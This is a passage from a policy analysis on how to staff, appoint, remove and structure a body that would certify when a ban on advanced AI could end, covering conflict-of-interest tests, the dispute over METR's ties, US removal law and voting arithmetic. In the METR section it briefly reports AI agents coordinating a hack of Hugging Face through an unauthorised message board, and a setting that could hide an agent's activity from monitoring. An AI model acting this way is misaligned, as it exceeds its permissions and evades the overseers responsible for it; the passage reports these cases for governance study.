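| Candidate | National Academies | Closed-mind test | Fair balance |
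|---|---|---|---|
| Ito | Accepted, with others to balance the bias | Accepted | Accepted if opponents of the ban also sit |
| Rahman | Accepted, with others to balance the bias | Accepted | Accepted if supporters of the ban also sit |
| Novak | Probably excluded | Accepted unless other evidence shows a closed mind | Accepted, possibly as the group's representative |

Ito's position can be defended. Signing the statement commits Ito to its two conditions for ending the ban, which are close to what the founding law would require anyway, but not to the view that they will never be met. If Ito had also written that no superintelligence could ever be safe, even the closed-mind test might exclude them. Rahman disagrees with the law, but judges often apply laws they would have voted against. Rahman should be ineligible only after promising to vote for resumption regardless of the evidence.

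Novak is the hard case for the last two tests, because neither is designed for an employer's interest. Novak's job is to argue for one answer, and Novak could lose that job by voting for the other. The National Academies' approach deals with this best, and it would treat a lobbyist paid by an AI company the same way. Novak could resign to take the seat, although a cooling-off period might then apply.

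### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 critics of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI agents, objected to its staff's marriages, friendships, former jobs and beliefs. The dispute began soon after METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had investigated how OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The agents had worked together over several days through an unauthorised message board. Also in September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI companies should give evaluators such as METR the same access as employees.

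Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Axios, 18 September) that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a great deal of money into AI safety. Curi also reported that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

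METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to judging what models can do.

The timing matters but doesn't settle the question, because the US appearance rule for officials covers an organisation that a spouse is seeking to join as a director, as well as one where the spouse already serves. An ethics office applying that rule would want to know when Christiano and OpenAI began to discuss the seat. Curi reports nothing to suggest they did so during the investigation. A certifying body could avoid this uncertainty by requiring members and outside evaluators to report a spouse's job talks when they begin.

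Two days before the Axios article, the blogger SE Gyges published a longer case against METR, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). It quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. METR had also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally count as conflicted, and Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the same test. Gyges also points out that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time, and that METR had only about 35 employees to check a company with thousands.

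The alleged ties to effective altruism are mainly through a charity called Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It funded the organisation from which METR split off, and several prominent METR employees used to work there. The charity's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the charity always expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

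Other critics objected to opinions with no connection to AI. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from an advocacy group that opposes what it calls the censorship industry, complains that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders. A view on immigration has no bearing on whether METR correctly described what OpenAI's agents did. A rule against opinions could cover views like this one if its drafters didn't limit it to the question the body has to decide.

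These complaints need different responses. An ethics office can verify a marriage, a job or a grant, and can reassign the person. Friendships and shared offices can look like conflicts, and somebody has to weigh them case by case. Sympathy for effective altruism is a belief, and on its own it should count no more than Ito's signature or Rahman's columns. It becomes relevant when combined with something else, such as a career that depends on the movement's donors.

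The ties also don't show that METR was lenient. In the pilot at Anthropic described earlier, a METR evaluator found and reported a setting that could hide an agent's activity from the company's monitoring. METR says it tries to remove conflicts and discloses in its reports any that remain. This is better than not disclosing them, but METR is still judging its own ties. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review the ties publicly, which would be a cheap way to find out how serious they are.

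The dispute did not stop companies from working with METR. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold none of its equity and to be financially and operationally independent of it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called them credible partners but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

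The criticism has since spread from METR to the wider field. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, found that many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, had close ties to both AI companies and effective altruist charities. The head of one member organisation, for example, had worked for OpenAI and then run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds have supported METR. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 is lenient about relationships with family, friends and colleagues, and omits recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. Most of these gaps concern jobs and relationships, so a certifying body could close them without asking what anyone believes.

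### One school of thought

Evaluators who all think alike can make the same mistake, even if none of them has a conflict of interest. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it warned that the outlook evaluators share with company staff could create an ideological "monoculture". CDT belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, so the warning comes partly from inside the field.

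Shared beliefs reduce the benefit of having many members. Suppose each of 13 members has an 80% chance of judging correctly whether a system is safe. If their errors are independent, a majority will be right 99% of the time. If they all rely on the same theory and are right or wrong together, the panel will be right only 80% of the time, no better than one member. Real panels fall somewhere in between, and nobody has measured where a panel of AI evaluators would fall.

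Kalkar and colleagues think the current school of thought focuses too much on catastrophes and too little on everyday harms. They have an interest too, since some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and might get more work if the field took a broader view. Their criticism also applies less to an exit decision, which would be mainly about catastrophe. But people who all worry about the same few disasters could still miss a different one.

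There is no tested remedy. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. They call for research into when and how evaluators' views influence their findings. In the meantime, they propose a sensible standard of neutrality that allows evaluators to have values and views about AI as long as these don't determine the finding in advance.

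Another of their suggestions could help test whether members meet that standard. Forensic laboratories check their staff's competence with sample cases, and Kalkar and colleagues propose sometimes hiding such cases among an evaluator's routine work. A certifying body could give members invented safety reports, some with a serious flaw and some without, and compare the mistakes of those who had supported the ban with the mistakes of those who had opposed it. If supporters kept finding flaws that weren't there, or opponents kept missing real ones, the body would have evidence of bias. But a body that handled few cases would struggle to disguise the invented ones, and members who suspected a test might hide a bias that would affect the real vote.

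### Balanced panels and undeclared panels

A founding law could deal with known opinions by giving seats to both sides or by barring anyone who has taken a public position. Giving seats to both sides lets everyone know where the members started. It also gives each side a member who will look for errors in the other's case, and the losing side may find it easier to accept a decision that its own people helped to make.

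The usual objection to balancing members' views is that members then act as delegates for their side. Someone who gets a seat as a supporter of the ban may feel bound to vote for it, and changing sides would seriously damage their standing with friends and colleagues. Campaign groups and companies would also have a reason to nominate their most loyal people. The FDA avoids part of this problem by denying industry representatives a vote.

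Delegates do the most damage when the law requires a large majority. The table below assumes the worst case, in which members with a declared position always vote for it. It also assumes that the evidence of safety is fairly strong, so every other member has an independent 80% chance of voting to resume.

| Panel of 13 | Chance of resumption, simple majority | Chance of resumption, two-thirds (nine votes) |
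|---|---|---|
| 13 undeclared | 99% | 90% |
| 2 for, 2 against, 9 undeclared | 98% | 74% |
| 4 for, 4 against, 5 undeclared | 94% | 33% |

With a simple majority, equal numbers of fixed supporters and fixed opponents of resumption nearly cancel out. With a two-thirds rule they don't, because four fixed opponents need only one more vote to block resumption, while four fixed supporters need five more to approve it. A panel with four of each would therefore favour the ban much more strongly than the voting rule alone does.

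Balance is also hard to define. Opinions on AI risk don't divide into two camps, since some people want a permanent ban, some want a short pause, some want faster development and others think the debate ignores present harms. Whoever lists the camps has a lot of influence over the result. Equal numbers can also misrepresent the field. If nine in ten specialists thought a safety method worked, a panel split evenly between believers and doubters would give the doubters five times their share.

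A panel of people with no declared position avoids these problems but has others. People who have never stated a view may still hold one, and a private conviction is harder to challenge than a published one. Officials who knew the candidates personally could still choose people who agreed with them, and outsiders would be less likely to notice. Excluding people with declared positions would also give a researcher who hoped to join the body in five years a reason to stop warning the public about a danger, or to stop saying that a danger was exaggerated.

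It seems better to choose members for their expertise, publish their past statements on AI risk, and limit how many come from each side. The limit matters more as the required majority rises. With a two-thirds rule, the middle row of the table is much safer than the bottom one. If the appointers can't find enough experts who haven't taken a public position, they should look for people who have changed their minds about AI risk, because a record of responding to evidence is more informative than a lack of public statements.

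### Fixing the standard before the vote

The body can also reduce the influence of members' opinions by deciding, before anyone sees the results, what evidence would be sufficient. Otherwise members can adjust their standards to suit the answer they prefer. For example, they can keep asking for more tests if they support the ban, or explain away a failed test if they oppose it.

Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for outside evaluators, who would record their questions, methods and evidence requirements before testing begins. The evaluators would have to document and justify any later changes, and their reports would separate planned tests from exploratory findings. They could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company would gain nothing by withholding information.

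A certifying body could ask each member to write down, before the final tests, which results would decide their vote. One member might write that they would vote to resume if three independent teams spent six months trying to get an AI system past its containment and all failed. Another might write that a single escape would be enough to vote no. If the teams all failed and the first member still voted against resumption, that member would have to explain in public what had changed. This wouldn't stop a determined partisan from setting an impossible standard, but colleagues would see the standard before the vote and could challenge it.

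Fixed standards also have drawbacks. Tests for advanced AI are still immature, and a standard written in 2027 might not cover the dangers of a system built in 2030. A company that knew the exact tests could train its system to pass them, so the body should publish the pass marks but keep the test material secret. Members would need a way to amend the standard, preferably by a large majority and before the results arrive. They should also keep the power to vote no if the tests reveal a danger nobody anticipated.

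Opinions would still affect the standard, because people who fear AI more will want stricter pass marks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that those who set the rules for evaluators should not also apply them. On that principle, the legislature would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the certifying body would decide only whether the evidence met that limit. Ito and Rahman could then disagree about whether a 1% risk was worth taking but agree, from the same test results, that the risk was above 1%.

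## Who should appoint and remove the members?

Someone still has to choose the certifying body's members from the people who are eligible under the rules about money and opinions. A politician who wants a particular exit decision could pick 13 honest experts who already lean that way without breaking any conflict rule. The power to dismiss members matters as much, because members who expect to lose their seats after an unwelcome vote are not independent. Under a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, the US president could probably dismiss at will the members of a body whose votes are binding. A US law creating the body would therefore have to protect the decision mainly through the nomination process, the voting threshold and the body's place in government.

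### One political appointer

The simplest method is to let one minister or president fill every seat. It is quick, and voters know whom to blame. But anyone who can sway that person can sway the whole panel, whether an AI company with access to the president or a campaign group with a sympathetic minister.

The US health secretary appoints and can dismiss the members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends who should receive which vaccines. On 9 June 2025 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, citing conflicts of interest.

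Kennedy argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the committee was a rubber stamp for vaccines and that most members had received substantial funding from drug companies. He cited a congressional investigation from 2000, which found that members who voted on a rotavirus vaccine had ties to companies developing rival vaccines. He also cited a 2009 report by the health department's inspector general, which found omissions on 97% of the disclosure forms filed by advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The inspector general found, too, that the CDC had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts for 64% of those advisers. These were serious failings, but the forms dated from 2007 and came from many committees besides ACIP.

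More recent figures are much lower. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, which is less than one person on a committee of 17. Members may have left some ties undeclared, but Kennedy published no findings about individual members to show it. The health department also gave a reason unrelated to conflicts, saying that without the dismissals the new administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028.

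Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, and one withdrew during the review of members' finances. Critics objected that several had little experience with vaccines or had campaigned against them. Two of the eight, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. That is also a financial tie, though Kennedy had complained about ties that could bias members toward vaccine makers, not against them.

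In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the appointments of most of the new members, along with the votes they had taken, because the secretary had probably broken the requirement that advisory committees be fairly balanced. The provisional order did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. The balance requirement limits whom a secretary may appoint but gives sitting members little protection.

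Democrats have dismissed committee members too. In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency, dismissed more than 40 members of two scientific committees, arguing that the previous administration had skewed their membership. Either justification might be sincere, and a founding law can't establish whether it is. The law can require an ethics office to make a written finding about each member before anyone removes that member over a conflict, a rule under which Kennedy would have needed 17 findings.

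### Legislative consent and party balance

For many US commissions, the president nominates members, the Senate confirms them, and the law limits how many seats one party may hold. At the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, no more than three of the five commissioners may come from the same party (Smith 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter*).

A confirmation vote lets the legislature reject an obvious loyalist, but it also gives lobbyists a second place to apply pressure. The Senate can stop a body from working by confirming nobody. Under a conditional ban, empty seats would keep the ban in force, so senators who opposed resumption could block it by not acting. Promises made at confirmation are also hard to enforce. Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor, voted to confirm Kennedy after receiving assurances about ACIP, and could only protest when Kennedy dismissed its members.

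A person's party is a poor guide to their views on AI. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI. A president could obey a limit on how many members come from one party and still choose people from both parties who all wanted development to resume. The limit also wouldn't force the president to fill the remaining seats.

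### Academies, open calls and lotteries

Scientific academies could nominate members, since they are better than politicians at judging technical skill. A weak version of this arrangement exists for the National Science Board, which oversees a large US research agency. The National Academy of Sciences and similar organisations can recommend members to the president, who is asked by law to consider the recommendations but may ignore them.

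Even a binding list leaves the appointer a lot of power if it offers several names for each seat. Suppose 30% of qualified experts lean towards the answer the appointer wants. An academy picks names at random for each of 13 seats, and the appointer chooses a leaning candidate whenever the list for a seat contains one. With *n* names per seat, the chance that a seat goes to a leaning candidate is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

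| Names per seat | Chance that a leaning candidate gets the seat | Chance that leaning members hold a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 6% |
| 2 | 51% | 53% |
| 3 | 66% | 88% |

In several American states, governors appoint judges from a list of three candidates. On a certifying body, a list of that length would usually let an appointer who knew the candidates' views turn a minority view among experts into a majority on the panel. Real appointers won't know those views perfectly, but many AI researchers have published their opinions. It would be safer to give the appointer one name per seat and allow rejections only with published reasons, perhaps once or twice per seat.

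The academies would then hold most of the power, and outsiders could capture them too. Academies elect their own members, so if most members of an academy share a school of thought, they can keep electing people who agree with them. AI companies employ some eminent researchers and could fund an academy's projects. Both companies and safety organisations would find a small nominating committee easy to influence, so its members should follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as the certifying body's members.

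An open call, like the one for the UN's AI panel, lets anyone apply, and outside reviewers can then score the applications. It can reach people academies overlook, including engineers without academic careers. But whoever writes the job description and picks the reviewers can still steer the result. For instance, requiring "experience of building frontier systems" would favour people from AI companies, while requiring "a record of work on catastrophic risk" would favour people from safety organisations.

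A minister who dislikes the reviewers' decision may also rerun the competition. In 2021 a British selection panel decided that Paul Dacre, a former newspaper editor whom the government reportedly favoured, was not suitable to chair the media regulator Ofcom. Ministers reopened the competition and Dacre could apply again, but he withdrew before it finished. A founding law could prevent this by letting ministers rerun a competition only when the reviewers find too few suitable candidates.

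With a lottery among qualified people, nobody makes the final choice of members. As in the first row of the table, a group that makes up 30% of the pool would win a majority of seats only 6% of the time. Companies also would not know in advance whom to hire, flatter or fund, which matters because the body may take a single vote worth an enormous amount to them. That advantage shrinks if only a few dozen people qualify.

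In November 2021, about 68% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to choose federal judges by lot from candidates approved by an expert commission. Whoever screens the candidates can alter the odds of such a lottery. If screeners admitted enough like-minded people to raise a group's share of the pool from 30% to 50%, the group's chance of a majority on the body would rise from 6% to 50%.

Even without interference, a random draw can produce a panel with lopsided views or no expert in a crucial field. Separate draws for each speciality would fix the gaps in expertise but would not guarantee a mixture of views, so the limit on members with declared positions would still be necessary.

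### Seats for states

Governments would probably have a role in choosing the members of an international certifying body, because states are unlikely to accept a ban if they have no say in when it ends. But if each state sends a delegate who follows instructions, the government controls that delegate's vote, and companies can influence it by lobbying their own government instead of the delegate.

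A company with a stake in a body's findings may try to influence who leads it. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Robert Watson replaced as chairman of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The next year the US government supported Rajendra Pachauri of India, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49. The memo doesn't prove that the company caused the change, since many developing countries also wanted a chair from a developing country.

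States could instead nominate experts who serve in a personal capacity, and bar governments from recalling their nominees. This would reduce governments' influence over members but not end it, because many experts would return to jobs at public universities or state laboratories.

### Removal for cause

For most of the past century, US law gave members of independent commissions strong protection against removal. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the FTC over policy differences. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court sided with the estate and upheld a law under which the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Under this kind of law, known as a for-cause rule, the president could not remove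 commissioners because of how they voted.

The ABA Journal reports that President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 and gave no cause. Slaughter sued, and lower courts ordered the commission to take her back. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The majority held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove the people who exercise it. The FTC exercises that power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The majority declined to define the outer limits of executive power, but treated enforcing a law against private parties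 as part of it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling upset a practice dating to 1887 and would cause chaos for agencies and lower courts.

A binding exit decision would probably count as executive power too, because it would change what private companies may legally do. Drafters could argue that the body only finds a fact and the statute itself ends the ban. No court has tested that argument since *Slaughter*, and it would be weaker if the body also inspected companies or issued licences.

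In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld limits on removing governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of what it called the bank's distinct historical tradition. A new AI body would have no such history to rely on. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the result as narrow because the administration had dismissed Lisa Cook for cause without letting her argue her case. The ruling is still a useful model for countries where for-cause rules remain valid, because a list of permitted causes protects members much better if the accused member can see the evidence and answer it before leaving office.

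Congress might try to keep some protection from removal by making the members "inferior officers", whom a department head or a court can appoint. The Court did not decide whether the president can dismiss such officers directly. In older cases it had allowed Congress to restrict their removal, though the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have put those cases in doubt. Inferior officers also work under a superior, so even if the members' jobs were protected, a cabinet secretary would probably have to be able to overturn their exit decision.

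The Constitution restricts appointments as well as removals. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an election commission because congressional leaders had appointed four of its six voting members and it had powers that only properly appointed officers could use. By the same logic, an academy or a lottery could supply names for a binding US body, but the president, a department head or a court would have to appoint the members.

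### Advisory, legislative or international?

Other kinds of body would be harder for a president to purge, though each loses some of its power over the ban.

| Kind of body | Could the US president dismiss its members? | Could it end a US ban by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal commission with a binding vote | Probably, at will | Yes |
| Advisory panel with a for-cause rule | Unsettled | No |
| Congress's own body | Probably not, if Congress controls appointments | No |
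| International body | No | Doubtful |

An advisory panel has the most obvious argument for protection from removal, because it would not enforce a law against anyone. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts accepting that some offices created by Congress do not come with executive power. But his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, which do little to support the case for a panel of scientists. Congress would also have to write the protection into law, since ACIP's members had none even though the committee was advisory. Even with that protection, the government could still ignore the panel's advice.

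Placing the body within Congress looks safer. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. The nearest model is GAO, the congressional audit office. Its head serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove them. But being part of Congress on paper is not enough. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, a presidential appointee with no for-cause protection.

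A congressional body could not lift the ban itself. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the head of GAO could not have the power to order budget cuts, because an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The body would have to report its finding, and Congress would then vote on whether to end the ban. This would protect the finding from the president, but it would leave the final choice to elected politicians, whom AI companies and campaign groups can lobby openly. Congressional leaders could also pack the body or cut its budget.

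The president could not dismiss the members of an international body, but governments acting together can remove its officials. In April 2002 the United States called for the removal of José Bustani, head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani thought the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq under the organisation's inspections. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003 and awarded him compensation, but by then he had been replaced.

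Members are better protected if a court can reverse their dismissal. The EU's Court of Justice can do this for the heads of national central banks, and in 2019 it annulled Latvia's suspension of its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, because the country had not supplied enough evidence of the alleged bribery. A Latvian court convicted him in 2023. Strong protection can therefore keep an official in office who later turns out to be guilty, and that risk is more serious on a body whose mistakes may be irreversible. Suspending an accused member and seating an alternate until a court rules would reduce the risk.

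An international finding might also have no legal force in the United States. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as binding US law. Congress would probably have to separately approve ending the ban, and a president could try to withdraw from the AI treaty.

If the main danger is a president who wants a particular answer, Congress's own body seems the best protected of the US options. An international body is better if the danger is that one country will decide for everyone. Neither would be safe from a determined majority of the politicians or governments above it.

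### Voting rules that survive a purge

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could limit presidential influence by requiring quorums and large majorities, since the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Whether this would work for a certifying body depends on the specific rules.

Suppose a 13-member body may have no more than seven members from one party, and the president's party holds seven seats. Those seven members favour resumption and the other six oppose it. If ending the ban takes two-thirds of the votes cast, the seven cannot end it when all 13 members vote, because they need nine votes. But if the president dismisses four of the opponents, nine members remain and the seven have more than the six votes needed. If the law instead requires nine votes however many seats are empty, the seven would still need the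 votes of both remaining opponents, so dismissals alone could not end the ban.

The president could still replace the dismissed members with people who favoured resumption. The Senate could refuse to confirm them, so the founding law should forbid temporary appointments that would let the president bypass the Senate. A party limit would do little to prevent this, for the reasons given earlier.

The same rule would make it easy to keep the ban. A president could dismiss five members and leave eight, too few to reach nine votes. People who think delay is the less dangerous error may accept that, but the law should at least make the obstruction visible. It could require the government to publish its reasons for each dismissal and fill each seat by a deadline, and create a right to sue if the government misses one. Drafters should settle these details at the start because, as Justice Neil Gorsuch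 noted in *Slaughter*, a president would probably veto a later attempt by Congress to take power back from an agency.

### Control without dismissals

A government can gain influence over a body without dismissing anyone. The United States tests advanced AI through a small centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

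On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics feared the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

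The report contains no evidence that anyone changed a finding. But the centre had already stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The administration had hired a director in April and dismissed that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now runs it as acting director. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the centre stopped publishing because of politics, understaffing or both.

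An informal reporting line is hard to challenge because there may be no order to take to court. The certifying body's founding law should state whom its staff answer to and forbid anyone else to instruct them. Staff could record every contact with the White House, AI companies and campaign groups about a pending decision, and the body could publish the record after the vote. The body should also have the right to publish its findings without another office's approval. These rules would not stop private phone calls, but an official who failed to record one would be breaking the law.

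### The bills in Congress

The three main AI bills in Congress show how American lawmakers now design AI regulators, although none would create a certifying body. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The regulator's leaders would therefore work under a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss at will.

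The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most explicit about who would be in charge. A single line in the July text's definitions creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the commerce secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The new one would need no confirmation, despite the official's broad powers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the under secretary would write the rules, receive incident reports, and license and oversee outside evaluators.

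The appointment matters partly because an under secretary who favoured the industry could exempt more companies from the law. The under secretary could raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which models and companies the law covers, but could not lower them to bring more in.

The bill's conflict rules focus on outside evaluators and auditors. The under secretary would have to find that an evaluator is independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and would have to revoke the licence if it lost that independence. Evaluators would report their funding sources and check their own staff for conflicts. A developer could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and could not make payment depend on the audit's result. The under secretary would be subject to the ordinary criminal conflict-of-interest statute, which does not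 cover the loyalty an official may feel to the politician who appointed them.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so its regulator's decisions would be more like a certifying body's than those of the other two.

The bipartisan SAFE AI Act would create outside checks on companies, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement does not mention who would appoint or remove the officials holding those powers. Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so they could add Senate confirmation, a right to publish findings and conflict rules for the regulator's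 leaders.

Lawmakers sometimes place few limits on whom an official may appoint. An earlier proposal, a June text from the House Science Committee (2026), would have the commerce secretary, acting through an under secretary, appoint the director of an AI centre within three months. The secretary would have to ensure that the director was experienced and qualified. Almost any senior engineer from an AI company would meet that test, and so would the research director of a group campaigning for a permanent ban.

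## How long should members serve, and should they rotate?

A member who can be reappointed has a reason to vote the way the appointer wants, even if nobody can dismiss them early. Longer terms reduce this pressure but make it harder for members to stay independent of the companies they examine. Someone who has examined the same three companies for eight years knows their engineers well and has approved earlier versions of their safety methods, so finding a serious fault may mean admitting an old mistake.

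A founding law can set how long a term lasts and whether members may serve another. It can also stagger terms so that they end in different years, and rotate members between cases so that nobody examines the same company for too long.

### One term or several

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members on five-year terms, and the president can renominate them. In 2023 President Biden nominated Jeff Baran, a commissioner since 2014, for another term. Opponents complained that Baran's votes had made it harder to build reactors. The Senate did not confirm the nomination, and Baran left when the existing term ended. The remaining commissioners could see that their voting records might prevent their reappointment, though nothing suggests that Baran had voted with reappointment in mind.

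Other bodies limit renewal. Members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates US auditors, serve five-year terms and can serve at most two. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced by acts.co.za, gives the head of its inspection agency a four-year term, renewable once. A two-term limit removes the pressure to win reappointment only during the second term. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term, so they never face reappointment.

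A single term suits a certifying body better than a renewable one, though the body would lose good members along with bad ones, and members near the end of their term would start thinking about their next job. The law also has to cover what happens if nobody has chosen a successor by the time a term ends. Members of the audit board stay on until a successor arrives, which keeps the seat filled but lets the appointer replace them at any time. Nuclear commissioners leave on the day their term ends, and the seat can stay empty for months. Having an alternate take over when the term ends could avoid both problems.

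### The arithmetic of staggering

If terms last T years and end at regular intervals, a government in office for g years fills g/T of the seats, or all of them if g is at least T. The table assumes one seat falls vacant each year.

| Board | Seats filled in four years | Seats filled in eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 members, five-year terms | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 9 members, nine-year terms | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
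| 13 members, 13-year terms | 4 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

A four-year government therefore chooses almost all of a five-member board but falls one seat short of a majority on a nine-member board. Term length matters more than the number of seats, because a government fills less than half the seats only if terms last more than twice as long as the government does. A US president who served eight years would fill eight of the nine seats. With 13-year terms, that president would fill eight of 13 seats, one short of the nine votes that a two-thirds rule requires. However, few people would stay expert in AI for 13 years without working in it.

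Unplanned departures upset the schedule. Suppose each member of the nine-person board has a 5% chance of leaving early in any year. Five seats are not due to fall vacant during a four-year government, and the chance that at least one of them does so anyway is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The government would therefore get its fifth seat more often than not. Real boards have lost members much faster. In the summer of 2025, three of the five nuclear commission seats came open within about two months, as President Trump dismissed one commissioner, another's term expired and a third resigned. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission dismissed the audit board's chairman and within months had named four new members to the five-seat board. Alternates chosen under earlier governments could fill unplanned vacancies for the rest of the original term, so that resignations and deaths would not disrupt the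 schedule.

### The chemical weapons inspectors' seven-year limit

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) calls itself a non-career organisation, and most of its professional staff may work there for no more than seven years. Member states phased the rule in under a decision that aimed to replace one-seventh of the staff each year and to have nobody it covered stay beyond the limit after 2009 (OPCW, 2003). *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) lists language staff, including translators, and support staff as exceptions.

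The seven-year limit stops a permanent bureaucracy from forming and regularly frees posts for people from other countries. But if everyone stays the full term and departures are evenly spaced, the average employee has served only three and a half years. In practice, departures come in waves. According to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), 35 inspectors reached the limit in 2023, and 21 of them led inspection teams. Their junior colleagues had also had fewer chances to gain field experience because of the pandemic.

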